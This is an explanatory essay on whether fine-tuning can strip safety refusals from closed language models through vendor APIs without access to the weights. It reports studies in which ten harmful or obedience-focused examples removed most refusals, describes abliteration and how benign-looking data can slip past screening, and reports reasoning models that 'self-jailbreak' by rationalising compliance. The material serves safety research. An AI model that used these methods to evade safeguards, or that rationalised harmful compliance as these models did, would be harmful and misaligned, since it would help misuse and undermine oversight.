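# Does removing a model's safety guardrails by fine-tuning require its weights? What the answer means for closed models

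## Weights, guardrails and fine-tuning

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The companies behind chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making explosives or drugs. Further training can weaken or remove those refusals. Many people believe that only someone with a copy of the model can do this, which would make it a problem for models that anyone can download but not for models that a company keeps on its own servers. Judging that view requires knowing what a copy of a model contains and where in the model refusals are located.

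The copy is a large file of numbers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, describes a model as layers of connected nodes that pass information forward. A weight is the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm compares what the model produced with what it should have produced and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this across billions or trillions of examples. When training stops, the weights stay as they are and determine what the model outputs for a given input. (Strictly speaking, weights are only one kind of parameter, but "the weights" usually means all the numbers set by training.) GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) puts the saved file at 350 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

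### Where the guardrails come from

Training happens in stages. In the first, pre-training, the developer trains the model to continue text, using an enormous amount of it. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal but has no settled habit of answering questions, let alone declining them. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

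Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI aimed to close that gap in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to produce similar answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt from best to worst. The team used rankings on some 33,000 prompts to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the language model answered prompts from a third set of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The ranking and scoring steps together make up reinforcement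 learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The effect was large for so little data. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times bigger. The safety gains were more modest. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but only when the prompt asked for respectful language.

Developers have since used the same techniques to train models to refuse requests. By 2023, instruction tuning and RLHF were the two most common ways of aligning a model's behaviour with human intentions. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) notes that Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat got its refusals from both, with training data about safety. A model's guardrails are the refusals and limits it learns from such training. They are imprecise. WXXI News' *These AI models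 are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that workers teach models when and how to refuse, but that some harmful requests still get through and users complain about refusals of innocent ones.

A guardrail of this kind is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and chemistry, not in a separate file. Bengio and colleagues describe such safeguards as "baked into the model parameters". Fine-tuning put them there, so it is not very surprising that fine-tuning can also disturb them.

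### Filters outside the model

A request can also fail for a reason unrelated to the model's weights. Most people use a model only through a product built around it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the two, describing GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Such a system may include an external filter, which is separate software that checks prompts or answers and blocks harmful ones regardless of what the model would have done. A block by the filter and a refusal by the model can look much the same to the user, since neither gives a useful answer.

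Fine-tuning changes the guardrails in the chat model's weights but not the filter, which is separate software. The filter can still block answers from a model that has lost every refusal, so a test in which harmful requests fail does not by itself show that the guardrails are intact. Fine-tuning may still affect what the filter blocks, because a retrained model may write differently.

Filters use extra computing power, and some attacks get past them. They also work only where somebody runs them. Microsoft and NVIDIA argue in a joint paper on downloadable models that once other organisations hold the weights, the provider's own safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" (summarised in Help Net Security, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026).

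### What fine-tuning computes

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Most of it is mundane. Customers adapt models to legal drafting, to medical notes or to languages that the original training data covered thinly. Often a carefully written prompt would do the job too, and it would leave the weights untouched, but Qi and colleagues observe that fine-tuning tends to give better and steadier results and saves the model from processing long instructions at every use. They write the whole procedure in one line:

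choose Δθ to minimise Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | [sᵢ, uᵢ]; θ + Δθ)

Each example i has three parts: the system prompt sᵢ, a standing instruction that tells the model what sort of assistant to be; the user's message uᵢ; and the answer aᵢ that whoever prepared the data wants the model to give. The sign Σ means that the penalties for all the examples are added up.

θ is all the model's weights before the fine-tuning, and Δθ is the change to them, one adjustment for each weight, so θ + Δθ gives the new model's weights. The expression p(aᵢ | [sᵢ, uᵢ]; θ + Δθ) is the probability that the new model, given that system prompt and that message, writes exactly that answer. The minus logarithm turns this probability into a penalty, which is zero for an answer the model is certain to give and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The model writes an answer piece by piece, and the probability of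 the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the pieces. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the penalty for an answer is the total of the penalties for its pieces.

An office might want every date in the form 2026-10-07. The staff write three examples (a real job would use more), each pairing a question about a date with an answer in that form. Before training, the model tends to reply with a friendly sentence and "October 7, 2026", and it gives the three wanted answers probabilities of, say, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01. With natural logarithms, the penalties are 3.9, 3.0 and 4.6, for a total of 11.5. The training algorithm works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the total, moves every weight a small step in that direction, and repeats. After enough rounds, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, and the total about 0.4. Although nobody has given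 the model a rule about dates, it will probably use the new form for a fourth date too, because the weights that changed are the same ones it uses for every other answer.

The sum covers only the examples, so it does not change if the new model can no longer do arithmetic, or no longer refuses what the old one refused, unless one of the examples tests for this. The method is also the same whatever the answers contain. A developer who wants a model to decline certain requests can use polite refusals as the aᵢ, and an attacker can minimise the same sum with compliant answers, a case that Qi and colleagues went on to test.

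Fine-tuning can store Δθ separately and leave the original weights unchanged. A low-rank adapter, usually called LoRA, is a small set of added numbers that the algorithm trains while the original weights stay fixed. For each table of weights W₀ that it adapts, the algorithm learns two much thinner tables, B and A. The model then computes with W₀ + BA, so BA serves as Δθ. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues shrank the file saved for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The small file works only with the original 350-gigabyte model, but one stored copy of that model can serve many adapters. They calculate that a hundred adapted versions need about 354 gigabytes in all, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred complete models.

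### Open-weight models, closed models and jailbreaks

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, such as DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. People often call these models open source, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is inaccurate for most of them, because the developers keep back the training data and training software. The paper, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, also stresses that release cannot be reversed. A company can publish a closed model's weights later, but it cannot recall copies that others have already saved.

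A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer and the partners that host it. Bengio and colleagues describe several levels of access. Some models can be used only inside the company. Others are available only through a particular app, or through an API, an interface that lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. The next level also lets customers have the model fine-tuned through an API. Models at all of these levels commonly count as closed because their weights cannot be downloaded. Calling a model closed therefore does not settle whether an outsider can have its weights changed.

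"Jailbreak" has a narrow and a wide sense. In their glossary Bengio and colleagues confine jailbreaking to prompts designed to get round a system's safeguards. Qi and colleagues use the word for fine-tuning that strips the guardrails out. The wide sense suits a discussion of fine-tuning better: a jailbreak is any means of getting a model to comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse, and a prompt jailbreak is one that manages it by wording alone. (Abliteration, which edits a model to suppress refusals, is a jailbreak in the wide sense only.)

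Prompt jailbreaks and fine-tuning change different parts of the formula. Someone who attempts a prompt jailbreak leaves θ unchanged and looks for a message u that draws out the forbidden answer, so the next attempt faces the same guardrails. Fine-tuning changes θ itself. If this removes the guardrails, that version of the model lacks them in every later conversation, and a plainly worded request may be enough to get the forbidden answer.

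Such an update needs the weights θ and a set of examples. The weights must be loaded on the machine that runs the training, because without them it can't compute the probabilities in the sum or work out which way to move each number. The examples are only text, which is easy to send, and the person who writes them doesn't need to own that machine or see the weights. Someone who wants the guardrails gone might therefore only need to send examples to whoever runs the training.

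## The argument that only open-weight models are exposed, and what "access to the weights" means

The belief that fine-tuning threatens only downloadable models leaves no room for such an arrangement. Written out in full, the reasoning behind it goes like this:

1. Removing a model's guardrails by fine-tuning changes its weights.
2. Changing the weights requires a copy of them.
3. Developers of closed models give no one a copy.
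4. So fine-tuning can remove guardrails only from open-weight models.

People rarely write out all four lines. More often a passing remark about who can get at a model does the work. The Financial Times made one in May 2026, in an investigation that also ran as The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Its reporters, working with the AI safety group Alice, used a free tool called Heretic to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes on ordinary hardware. They mention abliteration, the technique of editing a model to suppress refusals, and explain that it "cannot easily be applied" to Claude or ChatGPT because outsiders can't get at the underlying code. ("Code" is loose here, since what an editor needs is the weights.)

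The argument is right about abliteration, which requires reading the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer) and then changing its weights. Ordinary customers of a closed model can do neither. Even vendors that offer fine-tuning accept only training examples from customers, not edited weights. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service in 2023, the only training setting they could control was the number of passes over their data.

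The same reasoning does not work for fine-tuning, because the training algorithm picks the new values, so nobody has to write them in by hand. A reader who concludes from "abliteration can't easily reach ChatGPT" that nobody outside OpenAI can train the refusals out of its models has added a claim the newspaper did not make.

An older forum post about Meta's models, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, is easy to misread in a similar way. It warns that bad actors can use a model's full offensive capabilities "if they have access to the weights". That is a reason to worry about releasing weights, but not a reason to stop worrying about closed models, because the sentence says "if" rather than "only if". *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more carefully worded and calls the safeguards of open-weight models "more easily removed". This comparison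 can be true even if outsiders can also remove the safeguards of some closed models.

### Fine-tuning does change the weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by definition. It means choosing a change Δθ to the weights θ and then running the model with θ + Δθ.

LoRA changes the weights the model computes with. It keeps the original weights W₀ fixed, but the tuned model uses W₀ + BA, which differs from W₀ wherever BA is not zero. If "weights" meant only the original file, an adapter would change no weights. An attacker could then use an adapter to remove the guardrails without changing the weights, and the argument's first line would be false.

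The claim covers less than it may seem to, though, because someone can get answers from a model without guardrails and change nothing. Developers can keep a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request, without the training to refuse. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists access to such a model among the things a developer can offer outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities. The evaluators have no copy of the model and order no training. They just send prompts and read the answers.

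### Who needs the copy?

"Changing the weights requires a copy of them" can mean that the machine running the update must have the weights loaded, which is true. It can also mean that the person who wants the update must have a copy. The argument depends on this second meaning, because keeping the weights from outsiders protects a model only if outsiders need them to change it.

People can fine-tune a model without access to its weights if someone who has the weights will train it on their examples, and vendors have sold this as an ordinary product. As Qi and colleagues describe it, the customer uploads a dataset, the vendor trains the model in its own private environment, and the customer gets back a new endpoint, which is an address for sending prompts to the tuned model. The customer doesn't see the original weights or the new ones. The researchers used such a service to strip the refusals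 from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

This remained possible with later models. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned two closed models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, through OpenAI's API, and two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on Tinker, a hosted training service. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave maliciously or deceptively in general. Their bad examples were code with security holes. After fine-tuning, they asked each model open-ended questions and had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

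| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 (open-weight) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 (open-weight) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The middle column is the control, with matching training on code without the security holes. The two GPT models scored about the same after it as before, so their scores fell because of the content of the examples, not fine-tuning itself. The table is not a fair ranking of closed models against open ones, because OpenAI's service updated all the weights, Tinker trained adapters, and the settings differed. The scores also don't count refusals. But they show that two outsiders changed closed models' behavior well beyond the subject of the training data by uploading only text.

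A person may be able to hold a model's weights, change them, or query them. Holding them means having the file. Changing them means creating a new version, either by running the training or by getting someone else to run it. Querying them means sending prompts and reading the responses. A chat user can only query. A customer of a fine-tuning API can change the weights and query the result, but doesn't hold any weights. Someone with a very large model on an external hard drive holds the weights, but may not have the hardware to train the model or even run it.

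The customer may not have to write the answers either. In reinforcement fine-tuning the customer supplies prompts and a grader, a program that gives each answer a score. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, describes a loop that adjusts the weights much as the last step of RLHF does, except that the customer's grader takes the place of the reward model. In the notation used for ordinary fine-tuning, the aim is roughly this:

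choose Δθ to maximise Σᵢ E[ r(uᵢ, a) ], with each answer a drawn from p(a | uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here uᵢ is a prompt, r is the grader's score, and E is the average over the answers the model might write. The fixed answers aᵢ no longer appear in the formula. The customer controls u and r, while θ and Δθ stay on the vendor's machines.

This gives the customer real but indirect control. According to OpenAI's guide, the method can't teach a task the model never succeeds at, because there would be no good answers to reinforce. The guide also limits the method to one model, o4-mini. Microsoft (2026) offers the same kind of training for o4-mini on its own cloud.

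### Keeping the file private does not settle it

Some developers of closed models give copies to cloud companies, which need them to run the models for their many customers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes the arrangement for Bedrock, its service for renting models, in a documentation page titled *Data protection*. The developer delivers a model to Amazon, and Bedrock makes a "deep copy" of the developer's software for running and training it. The copy goes into accounts that Amazon operates and the developer cannot enter.

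A defender of the argument can easily fix this by saying that developers give copies only to chosen partners. But the conclusion still doesn't follow, because a developer could guard its weights perfectly and also sell fine-tuning to anyone with a credit card.

For the conclusion to follow, the argument's third line would have to be that no outsider can order an update from anyone who has the weights. If that is true of a model, outsiders can't remove its guardrails by fine-tuning unless the weights leak. Whether it is true depends on what each vendor sells, to whom, and when.

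Access to fine-tuning for a closed model can change quickly, as it did for GPT-4o. Microsoft gave companies until March 31, 2026 to become fine-tuning customers for the model. OpenAI closed its own fine-tuning service on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and from January 6, 2027 it plans to stop the remaining customers from starting new jobs. So in the summer of 2026, two companies could have requested the same update to GPT-4o, and one could have been refused because it had not bought fine-tuning before.

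A vendor can also keep its fine-tuning service open and reject particular jobs. According to OpenAI's guide, training files must pass an automated screening before a job runs. If such screening caught every harmful job, closed models would be safe from outsiders' fine-tuning, but mainly because of the vendor's checks rather than the secrecy of the weights.

### What "access" covers

Part of the confusion comes from the word "access", which specialists use in several ways. They commonly distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access, from shallowest to deepest, and "grey-box" is especially ambiguous.

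A person with "grey-box access" might be able to retrain a model or might only be able to read its logs, because papers use the term differently. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) uses "gray box" for a service that returns some extra information with each answer, such as the probability the model gave it. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI incidents, the grey-box investigator is typically a company that uses another firm's model and has its own logs and system prompts, but not the weights or the training data. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access.

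The meaning of "white-box access" varies too. The forensics proposal defines it as having the weights and the records of how the developer trained the model. Charnock and colleagues use it to mean being able to inspect and alter the model's internals, and they point out that a developer can offer this through an API while keeping the weights on its own servers.

The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a closed-weight model as one whose code and weights are not directly accessible, so calling a model "closed" doesn't settle whether users can change its weights indirectly through fine-tuning.

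The claim that removing guardrails by fine-tuning requires access to the weights is therefore true only if "access" includes being able to order an update to them, rather than just having the file. It is clearer to ask four questions about each arrangement.

| What the user can do | Does the user hold a copy? | Can the user cause an update? | Do external filters remain? | Can the vendor revoke it? |
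|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts only | No | No | Yes, if the vendor runs them | Yes |
| Send prompts and see token probabilities | No | No | Yes, if the vendor runs them | Yes |
| Upload training examples | No | Yes, the vendor trains | Yes, if the vendor applies them to tuned variants | Yes, both the service and the tuned variant |
| Supply a grader for reinforcement learning | No | Yes, the vendor trains on the grader's scores | Yes, if the vendor applies them to tuned variants | Yes, both the service and the tuned variant |
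| Train an open-weight model on a hosted service | Not necessarily, though anyone may download the original | Yes, the host trains | Only if the host runs them | The host can end its service, but nobody can recall the original |
| Download the weights | Yes | Yes, given suitable hardware | Only if the user runs them | No |

Token probabilities are the model's estimates of how likely each next word or piece of a word is. They give the user more information about the model, but no way to change its weights. If the service returned the probability of any answer the user supplied, the user could calculate the total penalty of 11.5 for the three examples about date formats. To lower that total by training, they would also need to know how changing each weight would affect it, and be able to change the weights.

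Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could use the probabilities to work out details of a model's size and internal layout. They add that full access to activations and training signals might let someone reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights. The "No" in the second column therefore holds for ordinary customers but is a little less certain for someone with deep access and plenty of time.

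In the rows about uploading examples and supplying a grader, the user can cause an update to the weights without holding a copy of them, which the original argument rules out. Hosted training can also make a copy unnecessary when the model is open-weight. Costa and Vicente's Qwen models were free to download, but they didn't need to download them because they trained them on Tinker.

The answers about filters apply to normal service, but a developer can make exceptions for people it trusts. Charnock and colleagues list switching off the filters as one option a developer can offer evaluators who otherwise only send prompts.

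The largest practical difference between a vendor's service and a download may be that the vendor can revoke access. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with the model they came from, and it plans to retire GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. A customer who had trained the refusals out of GPT-4.1 would normally lose the fine-tuned model that day. Someone who had done the same to a downloaded Qwen model could keep using it as long as they had the file.

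### A leak, an employee and a private variant

If someone stole a closed model's weights and posted them online, anyone could download and fine-tune them, even though the developer never released them. The developer could not filter the answers from a stolen copy or revoke it. That copy therefore belongs in the bottom row of the table, even if the company calls the model closed. The official service would still have its filters in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

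An engineer who trains models at the company may start fine-tuning jobs every day without having the weights on a laptop, because the file stays on the company's machines and the engineer only has permission to run jobs there. Like the engineer, a customer of a fine-tuning API changes weights without holding them.

The engineer, however, can do more than the customer. A customer normally has to use the vendor's training method, but an engineer may be able to replace the penalty formula, which Charnock and colleagues count as white-box access. The engineer may also be able to alter the version that everybody uses. A rule against outsiders ordering updates would not prevent this, because the engineer is an employee. Preventing it depends on the company's internal security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against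 insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

An outside customer's fine-tuning produces a tuned variant, a separate version that only that customer can call, and leaves that shared version unchanged. AWS explains that Bedrock copies the base model, trains the copy on the customer's data, and gives access to that customer alone. The customer doesn't receive the new weights, which Amazon manages and stores, according to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*. Microsoft also reserves a tuned model for the customer who ordered it. OpenAI promises the same, according to a passage from its website that a user quotes in the forum thread *Is the data I upload for fine-tuning used by OpenAI?* If a customer trains the refusals out of a variant of GPT-4o, the GPT-4o that everyone else uses still refuses the same requests as before.

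Removing guardrails by fine-tuning produces a separate model and leaves the original unchanged, whether the original is open-weight or closed. When the Financial Times reporters stripped the guardrails from Llama 3.3, they altered their own copy, and the files that Meta had published stayed as they were. Anyone who objects that a customer's private variant isn't a jailbroken GPT-4o would therefore have to say the same about the reporters' copy of Llama. The risk of misuse comes from somebody being able to use a capable model that no longer refuses, which is true in both cases.

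Even when only the customer can call a fine-tuned model, other people may see its answers, because the customer may be a business with users of its own. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model as a study helper for high school students and doesn't notice that the training has weakened the model's refusals. Only the company's software can send prompts to that variant, but the students write the prompts and would read whatever the model no longer refuses to write.

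## How fine-tuning removes refusals

The study helper is hypothetical, but Qi and colleagues supported their worry with measurements. In October 2023 they reported the results of fine-tuning two chat models. They downloaded the weights of Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and trained it themselves, but they could fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo only through its API. Both models are long out of date, so their scores don't show how a 2026 model would fare.

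### Ten examples

To measure refusals, the researchers collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 (most harmful), and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. None of the instructions appeared in the training data, so a high rate would mean that the model had become willing to follow harmful instructions in general, rather than having memorised a few answers. Each model had the same system prompt before and after training, so the prompt could not have caused any change.

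The most direct attack used training data that paired harmful instructions with compliant answers. The table gives the harmfulness rate, with the average score in brackets.

| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | Llama-2-7b-Chat (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% (1.13) | 0.3% (1.06) |
| 10 | 88.8% (4.75) | 50.0% (3.58) |
| 50 | 87.0% (4.71) | 80.3% (4.52) |
| 100 | 91.8% (4.82) | 80.0% (4.54) |

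Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. The researchers describe the resulting model as "responsive to nearly any harmful instructions", and the rate they measured was 88.8%.

The researchers produced a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with most of its refusals removed, without having a copy of its weights. This refutes the argument's second premise, that changing a model's weights requires a copy of them.

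After fine-tuning on ten examples, the closed model lost more of its refusals than the open one, but the training procedures differed, so the comparison doesn't show which model loses refusals more easily.

A second attack used ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful but were written to make the model put obedience first. It raised the harmfulness rate from zero to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2, which is a problem for any vendor that relies on screening training files.

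The tuned models still handled ordinary tasks well, so the training had not simply broken them. The scores are limited, however, because GPT-4 judged whether an answer violated a usage policy, and an answer can do that without giving a criminal much practical help. The researchers call their assessment of harm "somewhat conceptual".

### Harmless data

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on benign data, including Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. After one pass over Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama-2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Fine-tuning on Dolly raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 4.5% to 23.9% and Llama-2's from 0.6% to 12.1%. Fine-tuning on a third dataset, of conversations about images, raised Llama-2's rate from 0% to 18.8%. Each model's starting rate varies by dataset because each dataset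 came with its own system prompt.

These losses are much smaller than those the attacks caused, but the customers affected aren't looking for them. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, in both models and with every dataset. The researchers suspected that the original safety training had covered some categories better than others, though they could not rule out a bias in the pre-training text.

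### The first few words of an answer

Developers use thousands or even millions of examples in safety training, yet fine-tuning on ten can undo much of it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that this happens because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of an answer. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment.

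Refusals tend to start alike. Llama-2-7b-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful test instructions, and Google's Gemma used a single stock opening for 96.7%. To measure the effect of these openings, the team took the base version of Llama-2, which has had no safety training, and supplied the start of a refusal for it to continue. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the opening. In ordinary text, people who write "I cannot" seldom go on to give instructions, and a model learns this pattern before any safety training.

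Safety training can exploit this, because the chance of a harmful answer is roughly a product:

p(harmful answer) ≈ p(compliant opening) × p(harmful continuation, given that opening)

As an invented example, suppose a base model has a 0.8 probability of starting to comply with a harmful request and a 0.9 probability of continuing once it has started. The probability that it does both is 0.72. If safety training cuts the first probability to 0.02 and leaves the second unchanged, the product falls to 0.018. The model now looks safe, but it is still just as likely to continue once it has started to comply.

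The team found signs of this in real models. They compared the safety-trained and base versions token by token on the same harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)], summed over every possible next token v

For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the safety-trained model's predictions differed greatly from the base model's over the first few tokens and much less after that. When researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama-2 continued with harmful text in 42.1% of cases.

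"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" offers two possible reasons why safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. First, people who write example answers don't start giving harmful instructions and then break off to refuse, so the model never sees that done. Second, in RLHF, the reward model scores only what the language model writes. Once the language model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so there are almost no harmful continuations to penalise.

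Fine-tuning on harmful examples also mainly changes how the model begins its response. A safety-trained model gives compliant openings very low probabilities, so the training penalties, and therefore the changes, are largest there. The later tokens are already fairly likely. In a run on Llama-2 with 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful instructions that got a harmful answer rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

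The team's best evidence comes from an experiment that protected the opening. They multiplied each token's push on the weights by a factor

w = 2 / (1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

where p_old is the probability that the original model gave the token, p_new is the probability that the model gives it now, and β sets how strict the protection is. At the start the two probabilities are equal and w is 1, as in normal training. Once the token has become ten times likelier, w is about 0.02 if β is 2, the value the team used for the second to fifth tokens. With the value of 0.1 that they used after the fifth token, w is still 0.89. Training can thus reshape the body of an answer but soon loses its grip on the opening.

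With this protection, harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. Protection also helped with harmless data. Ordinary training on summaries of conversations raised Llama-2's rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, while protected training raised it to only 3.2% and produced summaries nearly as good. Ordinary training on the same summaries raised Gemma's rate only from 1.8% to 2.0%, so harmless data evidently doesn't weaken every model's refusals.

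### A worked example with log-odds

Log-odds show more clearly than probabilities how a modest update can turn a near-certain refusal into a near-certain answer. If p is the probability of refusing, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50%, positive when p is higher and negative when it is lower. This scale suits language models because a model gives every possible token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. When there are two options, the log-odds are the difference between their scores, and an update adds to or subtracts from that difference.

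In an invented example, a model has a 98% chance of refusing a certain request, so its log-odds of refusing are ln(0.98 / 0.02), or about 3.9. Fine-tuning lowers them by 8, to about −4.1, which reduces the chance of refusing to 1 / (1 + e^4.1), or about 1.6%.

The same shift has less effect on a firmer refusal. A request that the model refused 99.9% of the time starts at 6.9 and ends at −1.1, so the model still refuses it 25% of the time. A smaller shift of −2, such as harmless data might cause, lowers the 98% refusal rate to 87%, so the model complies about one time in eight instead of one in fifty.

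The example also shows why the change comes quickly. If the training data rewards compliance, the penalty is −ln(1 − p), and its slope with respect to the log-odds of refusal is p. The slope is therefore 0.98 at the start, close to its maximum, and only 0.016 at the end, so training pushes hardest against refusal while the model is still likely to refuse.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, gave harmful requests to five open-weight models that can write code and added up the probabilities that each model assigned to 22 common refusal openings. The totals ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 before harmful fine-tuning and from 0.03 to 0.07 afterwards. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the total fell from 0.86 to 0.05, a shift of about −4.8 in log-odds.

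Fine-tuning can weaken refusals outside the subject of the training data. Tian and colleagues found that harmful examples unrelated to programming weakened Qwen2.5-Coder's refusals of harmful coding requests more than harmful coding examples did. We would expect this if training mostly lowers a general tendency to refuse, and it fits the earlier finding that ten examples could affect responses to hundreds of unseen instructions.

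### Recognition without refusal

A model that has stopped refusing might no longer be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might still tell them apart and answer anyway.

Tian and colleagues investigated this with probes. A probe is a small separate classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to find out whether those numbers contain a particular piece of information, in this case whether a request was harmful. The team measured each probe by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

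They fine-tuned the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and two general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, on 300 harmful instruction-answer pairs. They then tested how well the probes separated 300 harmful requests from 300 benign ones. In the late layers of all three tuned models, the AUC stayed above 0.97, about where it had been before. But compliance with a set of 198 harmful coding requests rose from 8% to 98% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, from 25% to 97% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 31% to 97% for Llama-3.2-3B.

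So the models still contained the information needed to recognise a harmful request after they stopped refusing, though they may no longer have been recognising such requests. The researchers trained a new probe for each version of each model, and they claim only that the information can still be found, not that the original safety mechanism is intact. The direction in the activations that separates harmful from benign requests had turned by an average of 54 degrees across the five models, so whatever part of the model used to act on that information may no longer receive it in a usable form. A probe might also do well by picking up on subject matter, which a model could represent without any safety training.

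*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) studied models partway through writing harmful answers. The internal signal of harmfulness became clearer as the answer went on, but it showed up mainly when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and only weakly in the tokens of the answer itself. A model can evidently carry this signal and still keep writing a harmful answer for a long stretch.

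### Reasoning training can weaken refusals too

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers commonly make them by training an existing chat model further on mathematics, science or code. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested a range of open-weight reasoning models on 313 harmful requests. The original models had given unsafe answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning models did so 60% to 95% of the time. An answer counted as unsafe if it scored 2 or higher on a scale of 1 to 5, which is a low threshold, but the same threshold applied before and after the training.

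In many cases, the model used its notes to justify complying. Given a request about stealing customers' card details, one model wrote that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, although the user had suggested nothing of the kind. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and found it in roughly 20% to 60% of the cases where the model complied, depending on the model. The training data for one of the models, s1.1, contained none of the phrases typical of self-jailbreaking, so the model had not copied the behaviour from its examples.

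Here too the models seemed able to recognise harm. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases the notes correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When asked directly, the models labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe. (That second figure is weaker than it looks, because every request in the set was harmful and a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.)

Yong and Bach then tested whether the rationalising sentences contributed to the model's compliance. They built two measures from s1.1's activations, one for readiness to comply and one for the perceived harmfulness of the request. After a rationalising sentence, the compliance measure rose by 3.1 on average and the harmfulness measure fell by 2.9. When they had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer rationalised complying, both measures barely changed. Artificially raising the harmfulness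 signal just after a rationalising sentence brought back some refusals.

The model's recognition that a request is harmful may be present at the start and weaken as it reasons, which complicates the idea that recognition survives fine-tuning intact. At least for s1.1, adding only 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data raised the refusal rate above 95% without hurting its reasoning scores. Yong and Bach see a link with emergent misalignment, but in their case the training data was harmless.

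### What remains disputed

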